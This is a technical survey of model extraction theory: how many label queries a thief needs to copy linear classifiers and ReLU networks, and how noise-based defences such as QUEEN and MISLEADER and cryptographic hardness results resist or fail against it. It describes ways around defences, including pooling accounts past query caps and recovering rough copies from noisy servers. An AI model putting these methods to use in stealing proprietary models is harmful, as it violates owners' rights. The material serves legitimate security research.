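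For 64 weights and ν = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms, the formula for chosen inputs gives 6,400 labels at an excess error of ε = 0.01 and 640,000 at ε = 0.001. Random examples need about 70,000 and 6.5 million. Without wrong labels, the formula d·log2(1/ε) gives only 425 and 638. The known method for chosen inputs also multiplies the number of labels by the disagreement coefficient, which depends on how quickly the region where good candidates still disagree shrinks as they improve. If the thief accepts an excess error of ν or more, ν²/ε² is at most 1 and wrong labels no longer add to the number needed.

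When each label is flipped independently with probability 40%, the server's labels also have an error of 0.4, but the number of queries needed grows only as log(1/ε). This is because each label is 20 percentage points more likely to be right than wrong, whichever input the thief queries. In the construction with d groups, that gap shrinks along with ε, so each further digit of accuracy requires a hundred times as many labels.

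### A classifier that is vague near its boundary

A defender can therefore do better by making errors depend on the input. If the error rate varies but never exceeds some ρ below ½, Proposition 1 still applies, with ρ as the highest rate. A simple method that averages the labelled inputs loses its guarantee under such noise, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that the method of Chen and colleagues still needs the same order of labels. With two classes, the vote fails once the error rate reaches ½ on inputs that matter, because the most frequent answer is then no better than a guess. With many classes, the vote can still work at higher rates. If a ten-class server is wrong 60% of the time and spreads its wrong answers evenly, it returns the true label 40% of the time and each false label less than 7% of the time.

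In 2014, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed a linear classifier that works this way. The owner learns a Gaussian distribution over weight vectors such that almost any vector drawn from it classifies the data well. For each query, the server draws a new vector and returns the label it gives. Far from the boundary, the vectors all give the same label, so customers get stable answers. Close to the boundary, the label is almost random. On 15 public data sets, active learners that assumed Gaussian inputs typically ended with an error ten times larger against this server than against a fixed classifier with or without independent noise.

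Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried query synthesis against the same defence. They ran the plane-by-plane search, drew 1,000 weight vectors for each point it queried, and counted how often the resulting label differed from the original classifier's. On average, the labels differed close to half the time, so neither the search nor a majority vote could recover the weights. Both the ellipsoid method and the plane-by-plane search queried points very close to the boundary. An efficient learner has to query there because only those points split the remaining candidates evenly, but the server's answers are also least reliable there.

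Suppose the vectors follow a Gaussian distribution around the true one, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in every direction. A query of length 1 at a distance z from the boundary then gets the wrong label with probability about ½ − 0.4·z/0.01. At z = 0.0001, the correct label is less than one percentage point more likely than the wrong one, so a reliable majority vote on this one point takes tens of thousands of repeated queries.

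Plain learning from examples works despite the defence because it doesn't depend on points near the boundary. The thief queries random directions, multiplies each input by its label (written as +1 or −1), and averages the results. Components perpendicular to the true weights cancel because the noise is symmetric, leaving an average that points in the direction of the weights. The length of the average also indicates the noise. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that the algorithm reports failure if the thief guesses far too low a value for the scatter, so the thief knows to try a higher one.

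In their experiments, this reached a distance of about 0.1 from the true weights with at most 10,000 queries, which cost one dollar. A copy that close disagrees with the original on about 3% of inputs spread evenly in all directions. Reaching a distance of 0.001 took about ten million queries, or $1,000, compared with 700 queries for an undefended server with 64 weights. The defence thus protects the exact weights fairly well but does little against a thief who wants a rough copy. Their theorem guarantees a distance of 0.1 only after more than 100 million queries for 64 weights, though they noted that they could cut its constant by a factor of 100 or 1,000.

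### Can a bound set a query cap?

An owner who uses such formulas to cap a customer's queries can stop every thief only if the cap is below a lower bound, a number of labels that every learner needs. A theorem that 100 million queries are enough doesn't help set the cap, because it gives only an upper bound, a number of labels with which some learner succeeds. In this case, 10,000 queries were also enough.

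For a linear classifier, the owner can base a query limit on a lower bound, because the count of caps on the sphere applies to almost every target. With 64 weights, the bound is 839 labels for a copy at a distance of 0.0001. But preventing the 3% copy, at a distance of 0.1, requires a limit of 210 queries, which many honest customers would exceed. If the owner also flipped one label in ten, the limit could rise to about 395. Two customers who pool their answers can get past either limit. The lower bounds with 1/ε² are worst-case results, so they can't be used to set a limit for a particular model.

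Two recent defences for neural networks come with theorems that look like guarantees against a limited thief. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *QUEEN*, measure how much of each class a customer's queries have covered. The server maps each query to a point in a plane where the training images of a class form a cluster, and adds up the area around the points that fall near the centre. Once the total passes a threshold, the server returns false probabilities designed to make a copy worse when the thief trains on them. The theorem behind the threshold claims that a thief can't reach an error below ε, except with probability δ, after at most

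ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

honest answers to such sensitive queries. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 this is 184.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a copy's error on n random inputs is likely to be from its true error. About 184 random inputs are enough to measure the error of one fixed copy to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. With fewer inputs that accuracy is no longer guaranteed, but a thief may still have a good copy without being able to verify it. The number is the same for a threshold on a line and for a network with millions of weights. For ε = 0.001 the formula gives about 1.8 million unaltered answers, while binary search finds a threshold to that accuracy with ten. The formula therefore doesn't give the minimum number of queries needed for theft. It also doesn't give a number that is always enough to learn a copy, because a copy trained on the answers is not fixed in advance.

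QUEEN assumes that the thief has public images from the same problem domain but no access to the training data or the network's architecture, receives the full list of class probabilities, and trains on them with one of two standard loss functions. On CIFAR-10, after 50,000 queries with natural images, a thief who trained directly on QUEEN's probabilities reached 10% accuracy, the level of random guessing. The defence was much weaker against a thief who kept only the top label, who reached 81.2%, compared with 83.8% when the server had no defence. It also lowered the service's own accuracy from 92.7% to 90.0%, a slightly larger drop than this thief's. Chen, Zhu and colleagues suggest detecting linked internet addresses to stop a thief from spreading queries over several accounts.

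In *MISLEADER*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) replace the deployed model with three networks of different designs, whose predictions the server averages. The owner trains each network to match the original on normal data while a simulated thief tries to copy it. The defence does not try to recognise suspicious queries because, Cheng and colleagues argue, a thief may own data much like the owner's.

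Their first theorem assumes that the thief's queries follow the same distribution as the owner's data. It bounds the difference between the owner's training objective on n samples and its true value, and the bound shrinks as 1/√n. Here n determines how accurately the owner can estimate the objective. The theorem does not give the number of queries a thief needs.

The second theorem covers a thief who generates artificial queries. It assumes that the target and the copy are both Lipschitz, meaning that their outputs can't change faster than a fixed rate as the input changes. The copy's loss on natural inputs then differs from its loss on the artificial ones by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the two sets, which is roughly how far the artificial inputs would have to move to match the natural ones. This is only an upper bound, so the two losses could be equal even when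 the distance is large. The theorem therefore doesn't establish Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that a greater distance makes copying harder.

The experiments are better evidence than the theorems. Against a thief who received probabilities and made 20 million queries, MISLEADER lowered the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.4% to 40.7%. Against one who received only labels and made eight million queries, it lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 71.0%. The service became slightly more accurate. The number of queries was fixed in advance in each case, so the results do not show how many more the thief would need to recover the lost accuracy.

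Ari Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) proves that, under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient defence that inspects queries can both avoid blocking honest customers and stop every thief, even for models as simple as small decision trees.

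## How many label queries could a neural network need in the worst case?

A neural network with one ReLU unit is no harder to steal than a linear classifier. The unit computes max(0, w·x + b), and the output layer scales the result and adds a constant, so the label changes across at most one hyperplane. If the network has d inputs, a thief who can query any point needs on the order of d·log(1/ε) labels to copy it with error ε, up to logarithmic factors. With a second unit, the number of labels needed can grow as 1/ε. For networks with W weights, it can grow as W/ε, even if the thief has unlimited computing time.

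### An interval from two units

Consider a network with one input x and the output

f(x) = w − max(0, x − c) − max(0, c − x).

For any x, one of the two units outputs the distance from x to c and the other outputs 0, so f(x) = w − |x − c|. The label is 1 exactly when x is within w of c. Every interval corresponds to some choice of c and w, so two-unit networks include all intervals, a class for which no strategy has a logarithmic rate. At an error of 0.001 on evenly spread inputs, the thief needs at least 998 queries to steal a network with seven weights (counting the constants).

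The same idea works for d inputs and 2d units. The network subtracts both terms for every input, and the label is 1 when the distances |xᵢ − cᵢ| add up to less than w. Suppose the natural inputs are 999 equally common points, far enough apart that the regions around them do not overlap. Each region belongs to one candidate network, and any query falls into at most one region, so the argument for intervals applies unchanged. The lower bound is again 998, and in general about 1/ε, for any number of inputs. Querying points far from the data works well against a linear classifier but does not help here, because the label is 0 everywhere outside the small region.

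A network with four ReLU units can compute the functions that Wang and Dughmi built, which have a two-label proof but still take on the order of 1/ε queries. Three units produce the triangular bump in the boundary and the fourth passes on the height of the point, so Wang and Dughmi's lower bound applies to networks of this size.

### Many small regions

As with a single interval, a thief who already has an input labelled 1 can avoid the long search. If each input gets its own lower end aᵢ and upper end bᵢ, the 2d units compute

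f(x) = w − Σ (max(0, xᵢ − bᵢ) + max(0, aᵢ − xᵢ)),

which for very small w is positive only in a box. With 64 inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the thief starts from the known point and searches in both directions along each input. Sixteen labels locate each of the 128 faces to within 1/131,072, so 2,048 labels give an error below 0.001. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) gives a lower bound of d·log2(1/(4dε)) − 1 for boxes, which comes to 125 labels here. Both numbers grow only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

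But a network can have many such regions, and a known point in one of them says nothing about where the others are. To build one, take the bump

max(0, x − c + w) − 2·max(0, x − c) + max(0, x − c − w),

which rises to w at c and is 0 at any distance of w or more. Adding m bumps with different centres and subtracting w/2 gives a network with 3m units and 9m + 1 weights. It outputs 1 close to the m centres and 0 everywhere else.

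Suppose the natural inputs are N equally common points on a line, and the target labels a random 2εN of them 1. A copy that always outputs 0 has an error of 2ε. To reduce the error to ε, the thief must find half of the points labeled 1. Each query reveals the label of at most one point, and those points could be anywhere, so the thief has to check about half of the N points. Since m = 2εN, this takes about m/(4ε) queries. For m = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, there are 500,000 points, and the thief needs about 250,000 labels to steal a network with 9,001 weights. The number of labels grows in proportion to W/ε, where W is the number of weights.

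### Counting labellings

The VC dimension gives another lower bound, which can be much larger for deep networks. Let D be the VC dimension of the class, so that there are D points the class can label in all 2^D ways. Suppose the natural inputs are exactly these points, all equally common. A copy with error at most ε then mislabels at most εD of them. For any ε up to ½, at most 2^(H(ε)·D) labellings differ from a given one on at most εD points, where H is the binary entropy.

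As with the caps on the sphere, q labels lead to at most 2^q different copies, and each is good enough for at most 2^(H(ε)·D) targets. To cover all 2^D targets, the thief needs 2^q · 2^(H(ε)·D) ≥ 2^D, and therefore

q ≥ D·(1 − H(ε)).

For D = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, H(ε) is 0.469 and the thief needs at least about 531,000 labels. At ε = 0.01, the minimum is about 919,000. A thief who queries 900,000 of the points and guesses the rest is guaranteed an error of at most 0.1, so the minimum of 531,000 is within a factor of 1.7 of a number of labels that is enough on these inputs.

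The minimum holds wherever the thief places the queries, because the argument uses only the fact that each answer has two possible values. Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1990), in *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries*, applied the same reasoning to a learner who may ask any yes-or-no question, such as whether the third weight is above 0.7. Their bound in terms of the VC dimension gives about 260,000 questions for this example. They also showed that letting the learner make random choices and fail with probability δ lowers the minimum by only log2(1/(1 − δ)), which is at most one question when δ is ½ or less. The argument also holds if the copy is not a neural network. *Fast Quantum Algorithms for Learning Linear Threshold Functions* (2026) uses a similar counting argument for halfspaces and also allows copies from outside the class.

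With k classes, each answer carries up to log2 k bits, but there may also be more labellings to tell apart. If the class can give each of the D points any of the k labels, the minimum becomes

q ≥ D·(1 − (H(ε) + ε·log2(k − 1))/log2 k),

for ε up to 1 − 1/k. For ten classes, D = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, it is about 763,000, more than with two classes. If the class can give each of the D points only two of the ten labels, there are no more labellings than before. Queries elsewhere could still return any of the ten labels, so the provable minimum falls to 531,000/3.32, or about 160,000.

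A thief might also have some random examples. The count of one-bit answers does not cover these, because an example also reveals where a natural input lies. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) studies learners who receive random positive examples, may also make membership queries, and must never label an input 1 if the target labels it 0. It proves that when the error and failure probability are both 1/3, such a learner needs at least (D − 1)/9 examples and queries in total. For the same error, the counting formula gives about D/12 queries.

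Even tiny networks are impossible to learn if the attacker must be certain that the copy never outputs 1 wrongly. Two ReLU units can compute w + |x − c|, which is positive everywhere when w > 0 and everywhere except at c when w = 0. Hanneke and colleagues proved that no finite number of examples and queries is enough to learn a class like this, which contains the function that is always 1 and, for every point, the function that is 0 only there. An attacker who tolerates a few false positives can ignore a single point.

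### The VC dimension of a ReLU network

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the largest VC dimension among ReLU networks with W weights and L layers is between c·W·L·log(W/L) and C·W·L·log W, for some constants c and C. The lower bound assumes that W is much larger than L. The VC dimension of a linear classifier without an offset equals its number of weights, but that of a deep network can be many times its number of weights.

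The proof of the lower end constructs a network that stores many labels in each weight. The input has a block of n numbers and a block of m numbers, and each block contains a single 1 and is otherwise zero. There are n·m such inputs, and the network must be able to give them any combination of labels. For each position in the first block, it stores m labels as the binary digits of one weight. The first unit outputs the weight for the position that holds the 1, and the following layers extract its digits, r at a time. They use 2^r small networks in parallel, each detecting whether the number lies in a particular interval, much like the two-unit network above. The interval that contains the number determines its first r digits. The network then subtracts these digits, rescales the remainder and repeats. The last layers output the digit at the position of the 1 in the second block.

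Bartlett and colleagues give exact sizes for this network. It has 3 + 5k layers, where k is m/r rounded up, and

2 + n + 4m + k·((11 + r)·2^r + 2r + 2)

weights, and its VC dimension is at least m·n. For a million weights, the best choices of r and n lead to the following values.

| Layers | Digits per stored weight | VC dimension of this network, at least | VC dimension of any such network, at most | Labels needed for an error of 0.1 |
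|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 10.9 million | 248 million | 5.8 million |
| 13 | 22 | 20.0 million | 413 million | 10.6 million |
| 53 | 90 | 80.7 million | 1.8 billion | 42.9 million |

The fourth column uses the explicit constants in their upper bound and assumes the worst arrangement of a million weights. The last column applies D·(1 − H(ε)) to the third column. At Amazon's 2016 price, the minimum of 10.6 million labels would cost about $1,060.

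The theorem does not account for the limited precision of weights in real networks. If each weight has b bits, W weights can produce at most 2^(bW) different functions, so the VC dimension is at most b·W. A million 32-bit weights can't have a VC dimension above 32 million, so the 53-layer network is impossible at that precision. With 8-bit weights the limit is 8 million, and the VC-dimension argument can't show that more than about 4.2 million labels are needed for an error of 0.1.

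### How much choosing the queries can gain

Kulkarni and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Blumer and others that on the order of D/ε random labelled examples, up to a factor of log(1/ε), are enough for any class of VC dimension D and any distribution of inputs. The bound is usually stated as the larger of (8D/ε)·log2(13/ε) and (4/ε)·log2(2/δ). For D = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, this is about 562 million, around a thousand times the 531,000 labels that a thief who chooses the queries must use.

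Most of that difference comes from loose constants. If the D points are equally common and have random labels, n random examples miss a share e^(−n/D) of them, and guessing gets half of those right. The error then falls to 0.1 after 1.61 million examples. A thief who chooses the queries can reach the same error with 800,000 by never querying a point twice.

Choosing queries helps more when the difficult inputs are rare. Suppose ε = 0.01, and 94.6% of natural inputs are copies of a single point whose label is known, while the other 5.4% are spread over the D points. A thief who uses random examples draws the common point nearly every time and needs about 18.4 million examples. A thief who queries only the rare points needs 632,000, which is 29 times fewer. This ratio grows as 1/ε.

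Kulkarni and colleagues proved that a thief who knows the distribution cannot achieve savings of a larger order than this. Let N(ε) be the smallest number of classifiers such that every function in the class is within ε of one of them. Any learner needs at least log2((1 − δ)·N(2ε)) yes-or-no answers, while (32/ε)·ln(N(ε/2)/δ) random examples are enough. Since the logarithms of N(2ε) and N(ε/2) are usually similar, being able to ask any question reduces the number of answers needed by a factor of about 1/ε, ignoring constants and the dependence on δ. At a fixed error of 10%, this factor does not grow with the size of the network. The large savings for linear classifiers, whose count drops from d/ε to d·log(1/ε), appear only as ε becomes small.

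Choosing queries helps even less for networks with many small regions. In the example with 500,000 points, covering half of them takes about 347,000 labels with random examples and 250,000 with chosen queries, a saving of only 28%. A network with one input and 3,000 units has at most 3,001 linear pieces, each of which changes sign at most once, so its VC dimension D is at most 3,002. On the order of D/ε random examples, about three million before constants and logarithms, are therefore enough for any distribution. In the worst case, choosing the queries reduces this number by at most a constant and a logarithmic factor.

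For deeper networks, the upper and lower bounds are further apart. On the order of W·L·log(W)/ε random examples are enough, up to a factor of log(1/ε), while a thief who chooses the queries may need on the order of W/ε or W·L·log(W/L), whichever is larger. Choosing the queries can therefore reduce the worst-case number by at most a factor of about L·log W or 1/ε, whichever is smaller, again ignoring constants and log(1/ε). Nobody has proved that a thief can save this much on deep networks.

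### The hardest function and the hardest inputs

These lower bounds assume that the thief chooses a strategy first, and that an opponent who knows it then chooses both the target and the distribution of natural inputs. The bounds depend on both choices. A network with a tiny positive region is hard to copy only if a noticeable share of the inputs falls in that region, and the VC-dimension argument draws its inputs only from a set of points that the class can label in every possible way.

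In that setting, almost all targets are hard to copy. With 530,000 labels instead of 531,000, a thief would succeed on at most about a 2^(−1000) fraction of the 2^D labellings. But almost all of these labellings look like a million coin flips, and each weight in the construction of Bartlett and colleagues stores a string of such flips. A network trained on data with regular patterns may be far easier to copy, but the bounds don't show how much easier.

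The opponent is stronger still if the thief does not know the distribution. Kulkarni and colleagues proved that a learner who gets no random examples can then learn only finite classes, even with arbitrary yes-or-no questions. For any finite list of copies, there is a function in an infinite class and a distribution on two points for which every copy on the list is wrong half the time. Unlabelled natural inputs solve this problem, and the counts above do not include them. If each random example did count towards the total, Kulkarni and colleagues conjectured that yes-or-no questions would save only a constant factor for classes in which every function has others arbitrarily close to it. However, Eisenberg and Rivest (1990), in *On the Sample Complexity of PAC-Learning Using Random and Chosen Examples*, proved that for a simple class, assuming a smooth distribution reduces the total to a number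 logarithmic in 1/ε.

A thief limited to a pool of inputs can need many queries to steal even a single ReLU unit. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) considers a server that returns the unit's exact numerical output. With a pool of m inputs, the thief still needs on the order of d/(p·log m) queries, up to logarithmic factors, where p is the share of inputs with a nonzero output. This is the same order as for a halfspace with a rare label. A thief who can query any point needs fewer.

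The bounds of order 1/ε rely on regions that can be arbitrarily small. *Active Learning with Neural Networks* (Zhu, 2022) avoids these bounds by assuming that labels are random and that the probability of the label 1 changes smoothly with the input. If the copy may also decline to answer, a number of labels polynomial in log(1/ε) is enough. Smoothness means that any region where one label is clearly more likely has a minimum width, so a learner can find such regions by searching a grid of fixed spacing. A server that always returns a network's true label does not meet this assumption because the probability jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary.

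Even with this assumption, a grid in d dimensions has exponentially many points, and *Interactive Machine Learning* proves that the learner cannot always avoid needing exponentially many labels. In the hard case, the probability of the label 1 is a single ReLU plus a constant. If the penalty for declining to answer is ½ − γ times the penalty for a mistake, any active learner may need at least γ^(−Ω(d)) labels. With γ = 0.1 and 64 inputs, this would be 10^64 if the hidden constant in the exponent were 1. The theorem applies only when ε is small enough. At any fixed ε, a number of random examples polynomial in d is enough to find a classifier within ε of the best one, because the best classifier without the option to decline is a halfspace or a constant.

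## Can computing time protect a neural network when queries do not?

A thief who has enough labels to determine a neural network may still have no practical way to find it. A network with a million 8-bit weights can compute at most 2^8,000,000 functions. A function that disagrees with the target on more than 10% of natural inputs matches it on n random ones with probability at most 0.9^n. After 53 million random labels, which would cost $5,300 at Amazon's 2016 price, the chance that any such function still fits is below 5%. The thief then only needs to find a network of the same design that fits all the labels. But there are far too many settings of the weights to try them all, and nobody knows an efficient method that always finds one that fits.

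Nobody has proved such a method impossible, either. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains that if P = NP, an efficient algorithm could find a function that fits the data from any reasonable class, including all circuits of polynomial size. A proof that theft takes too long must therefore rest on an unproven assumption at least as strong as P ≠ NP. Many of these proofs assume that a particular kind of cipher is secure.

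### Functions that look random

A pseudorandom function family contains one function for each key of n bits. Anyone who knows the key can compute the function quickly, but someone without the key who has only polynomial time cannot tell a function with a random key from one whose outputs are independent coin flips, even by querying it on chosen inputs. For n = 128, the family has 2^128 members, out of 2^(2^128) functions from 128 bits to one bit. Such families exist if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

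Valiant observed in 1984 that no efficient learner can copy these functions. Suppose a thief had an efficient method that made a few queries to any function in the family and produced a copy that was right on 90% of inputs. Someone could then use the method to test whether a box holds a pseudorandom function or a truly random one. They would run the method, answering its queries with the box's outputs, then pick 100 new inputs at random and compare the copy's predictions with the box's answers.

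If the box holds a pseudorandom function, the copy is right about 90 times. If it holds a truly random function, each new output is a coin flip unrelated to any earlier answer, so the copy is right about 50 times. Calling the function pseudorandom when the copy is right more than 70 times, and random otherwise, gives the wrong answer less than once in 10,000 trials. This would be an efficient way to tell the two apart, which the definition of a pseudorandom function rules out, so the thief's method can't exist.

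The argument applies to any copy that runs in reasonable time, whether it is a network, a decision tree or some other program. It also rules out copies that are barely better than guessing, because with 40,000 new inputs the same test can distinguish a copy that is right 51% of the time from one that is right half the time, with about a 2% chance of error. Extra queries don't help as long as their number is polynomial. About 140 labels determine a 128-bit key, but they are little use to a thief, because a computer that tested a trillion keys per second would need about 10^19 years to try every key.

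*Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) proves a converse for typical classes of circuits. If every efficient learner fails on some function in the class, then the class can compute pseudorandom functions.

### From ciphers to threshold circuits

Michael Kearns and Valiant showed hardness in a different way, using public-key encryption. In a simplified form of the RSA cipher, anyone can encrypt a message x by computing the remainder when x³ is divided by a public number N, the product of two secret primes. Decrypting a message takes a secret exponent d, which is easy to calculate from the primes. An eavesdropper can encrypt any number of messages, and each ciphertext paired with its message is a labelled example of the decryption function. If an efficient learner could generalize from these examples, the eavesdropper could read other people's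 messages.

Decryption seems to require a deep circuit because it squares the ciphertext repeatedly. Kearns and Valiant avoided this by making the squares part of the input. For example, if N = 55 = 5·11, the secret exponent d is 27. For the ciphertext 8, the input is the list 8, 9, 26, 16, 36, which are the remainders of 8 to the powers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 when divided by 55. Because 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, decryption multiplies 8, 9, 16 and 36. The product leaves the remainder 2, which is the original message (2³ = 8). Anyone can compute the list from the ciphertext, so including it reveals nothing new. The remaining multiplication needs only a constant number of layers of majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Servedio reports that under this kind of assumption, no efficient algorithm learns such circuits from random examples.

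This does not cover a thief who chooses the queries, because the eavesdropper cannot decrypt ciphertexts the learner chooses. Angluin and Michael Kharitonov covered this case by starting from ciphers believed to stay secure even if an attacker can have other ciphertexts decrypted. Such an attacker can answer all of the learner's queries, so an efficient learner with membership queries would break the cipher.

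Pseudorandom functions lead to the same conclusion when all bit strings are equally likely. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold showed that five layers of majority gates can compute them if factoring certain integers is hard. A later construction needs only four layers and relies on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which underlies many systems for exchanging keys. Roughly, the assumption is that someone who sees g^a and g^b in a suitable group cannot efficiently tell g^(ab) from a random element.

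Two ReLU units can implement a majority gate. For a whole number t, max(0, t) − max(0, t − 1) is 1 if t is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. If t is the sum of five bits minus 2, this difference is their majority. So a network with L hidden layers can compute the same output as a circuit with L layers of majority gates on every string of bits.

### Queries between the bits

But a thief can send a network any real numbers, and a ReLU network's output changes continuously, so its outputs at points between two bit strings might reveal how it works. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues prevented this in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022), using a construction from Daniely and Vardi's *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021).

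The first layer turns each input into a bit, which is 0 below −δ and 1 above δ. In between, ReLU units can only draw a sloping line from 0 to 1. The network therefore also computes a penalty for each input, which is 1 within δ of zero and falls to 0 at a distance of 2δ. If f is the pseudorandom function, the network outputs

max(0, f(bits) − sum of the penalties).

If any input is within δ of zero, the penalties add up to at least 1 and the output is 0 for every key. Otherwise every bit is exact, and the output depends only on the value of f on those bits and on penalties anyone can calculate. For example, with δ = 0.01, the query (0.7, −1.2, 0.5) returns f(1, 0, 1), while (0.7, −1.2, 0.004) returns 0.

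Someone who can query f only on bits can therefore answer any query to the network by rounding the inputs to bits, querying f on them and subtracting the penalties. A thief who could steal the network efficiently could then also copy f efficiently, which Valiant's argument rules out.

Chen, Gollakota and colleagues prove (Theorem 6.1) that if polynomial-size networks with L hidden layers can compute pseudorandom functions, then no efficient learner can copy every polynomial-size network with L + 2 hidden layers. This holds even if the learner may query any point and receives the exact numerical output. The inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and a copy succeeds if its average squared error is at most 1/16, compared with about 1/4 for always answering ½. Under the Diffie–Hellman assumption, copying is hard for networks with six hidden layers. If linear equations with small random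 errors are hard to solve, copying is hard for some constant number of layers.

The theorem is about numerical outputs, but its conclusion also holds for hard labels. Suppose the server returns 1 if the output is above ½ and 0 otherwise. The output determines the label, so the same simulation answers all of the thief's queries. Away from the penalty zone, the label is the value of the pseudorandom function, and no efficient thief can predict it noticeably better than chance. Hard labels also make the outer max(0, ·) unnecessary, because zero and negative outputs get the same label. Without that layer, five hidden layers are enough under the Diffie–Hellman assumption.

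These networks need very large weights. With 128 inputs, δ must be about 0.00005 to keep the share of Gaussian inputs that incur a penalty near 1%, so the line rising from 0 to 1 has a slope of about 10,000.

### One hidden layer and awkward inputs

With hard labels and an arbitrary input distribution, a single hidden layer can be enough to make theft infeasible. For example, a filter might flag a transaction if it is foreign and comes from a new account, or if it is large and takes place at night. This rule is a DNF formula, an OR of several ANDs. One ReLU unit can compute an AND of k conditions as max(0, s − (k − 1)), where s is the number of conditions that hold. The result is 1 if all k hold and 0 otherwise. Adding up these units and subtracting ½ gives a network whose output is positive exactly when the rule applies.

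Angluin and Kharitonov proved, under a plausible assumption about one-way functions, that if DNF formulas of polynomial size are hard to learn from random examples, membership queries don't make them easy. Their proof attaches a digital signature to each natural input and gives every input without a valid signature the same label. Because the thief can't forge signatures, made-up inputs reveal nothing. Daniely and Vardi proved that DNF formulas are hard to learn from random examples if a certain kind of pseudorandom generator exists, in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. Under both assumptions, the two results imply that no efficient thief who sees only labels can copy every network with one hidden layer on every distribution of bit strings.

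How hard the filter is to steal depends heavily on the distribution of inputs. When all bit strings are equally common, the filter is easy to steal from labels alone, because an algorithm that Jeffrey Jackson published in 1997 learns any DNF formula from membership queries in time polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of ANDs and 1/ε.

### Hardness that chosen queries can remove

Many hardness theorems for small networks cover only learners that receive random examples. One much-studied class is intersections of k halfspaces, functions that output 1 if the input is on the correct side of all k hyperplanes. A network with k ReLU units can represent any of them. No one knows whether intersections of two halfspaces can be learned from random examples in polynomial time.

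Tiegel (2026), in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, proves that learning takes more than polynomial time once the number of halfspaces grows faster than log log N, where N is the number of inputs. Earlier results under comparable assumptions needed more than log N halfspaces. For a million inputs, log2 N is about 20 and log2 log2 N is about 4.3, though the theorem describes only how the number must grow. The result holds even if the learner may output any kind of copy and needs to do only slightly better than chance. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can find even approximately the shortest vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

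The proof uses inputs that look Gaussian in every direction except one, where they lie in thin parallel layers. A learner given random examples has great difficulty finding this hidden direction, but a thief who chooses queries doesn't need to infer it from how the inputs are distributed. Starting from an input labelled 1, the thief can move along a line until the label changes, which gives a point on one of the hyperplanes, and then search for that hyperplane plane by plane, as for a single halfspace. With ten hyperplanes and 64 inputs, getting within a distance of 0.0001 of each hyperplane takes about 15,000 labels. This works only if lines from the starting point reach all the hyperplanes, so it isn't guaranteed to work for every intersection. When all bit strings are equally likely, there is a guaranteed method. Servedio cites an algorithm by Parikshit Gopalan, Adam Klivans and Raghu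 Meka that uses membership queries to learn any combination of k halfspaces on n inputs in time (n/ε)^O(k), which is polynomial for a fixed k.

Tiegel also proves a bound that needs no assumption, for learners restricted to statistical queries. A statistical query returns the average of some quantity over the natural inputs and their labels, possibly with a small error, so it is different from a label query. Learning k halfspaces from such queries takes either exponentially many of them or answers accurate to N^(−Ω(k)).

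Training by gradient descent on a full data set fits this model because each step uses an average. Kearns showed that no efficient learner of this type can learn an unknown parity. Yet a thief who can choose queries learns a parity on 64 bits from 64 labels. Each query sets a single bit to 1, and the label shows whether the parity includes that bit. A proof that gradient descent can't learn a function therefore doesn't protect that function from theft.

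### What a numerical output adds

If the server returns the network's exact output, a network with one hidden layer can provably be stolen in polynomial time. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm that works for an arbitrary network of this kind, whose output is a sum of ReLU units, each multiplied by +1 or −1. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the number of input variables, the number of units, 1/ε and bounds on the sizes of the weights and offsets, where ε is the average squared error on Gaussian inputs.

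The algorithm uses the fact that the output is linear on each side of a unit's boundary and that its slope changes by that unit's weights when an input crosses it. Consider

F(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1) + max(0, x₁ + x₂).

The thief queries (0.25, 0), (0.35, 0) and (0.25, 0.1) and receives 0.25, 0.35 and 0.35, so the slopes are 1 in both directions. At (1, 0), (1.1, 0) and (1, 0.1), the outputs are 2, 2.3 and 2, so the slopes are 3 and 0. The difference, (2, −1), equals the weights of the first unit. Six queries are enough to find these weights if the thief knows that a single boundary lies between the two places. If the server returned only whether F exceeds 1, the same queries would give 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and the thief would learn nothing about the slopes.

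Finding the boundaries is harder. With either exact outputs or labels, the thief needs about 1/δ queries to find a peak of width δ in a function that is zero everywhere else, so exact outputs don't reduce the number of queries to log(1/ε) for every network. They help when the weights are bounded, because this limits the height of a narrow peak. With slopes of 1 and −1, the peak is only δ/2 high and the integral of its square is δ³/12, so a thief who wants a small squared error can ignore very narrow peaks. With labels, a peak that barely crosses the cutoff matters as much as a tall one. For the same reason, a copy with a small squared error may often give the wrong label if many of the target's outputs lie close to the cutoff.

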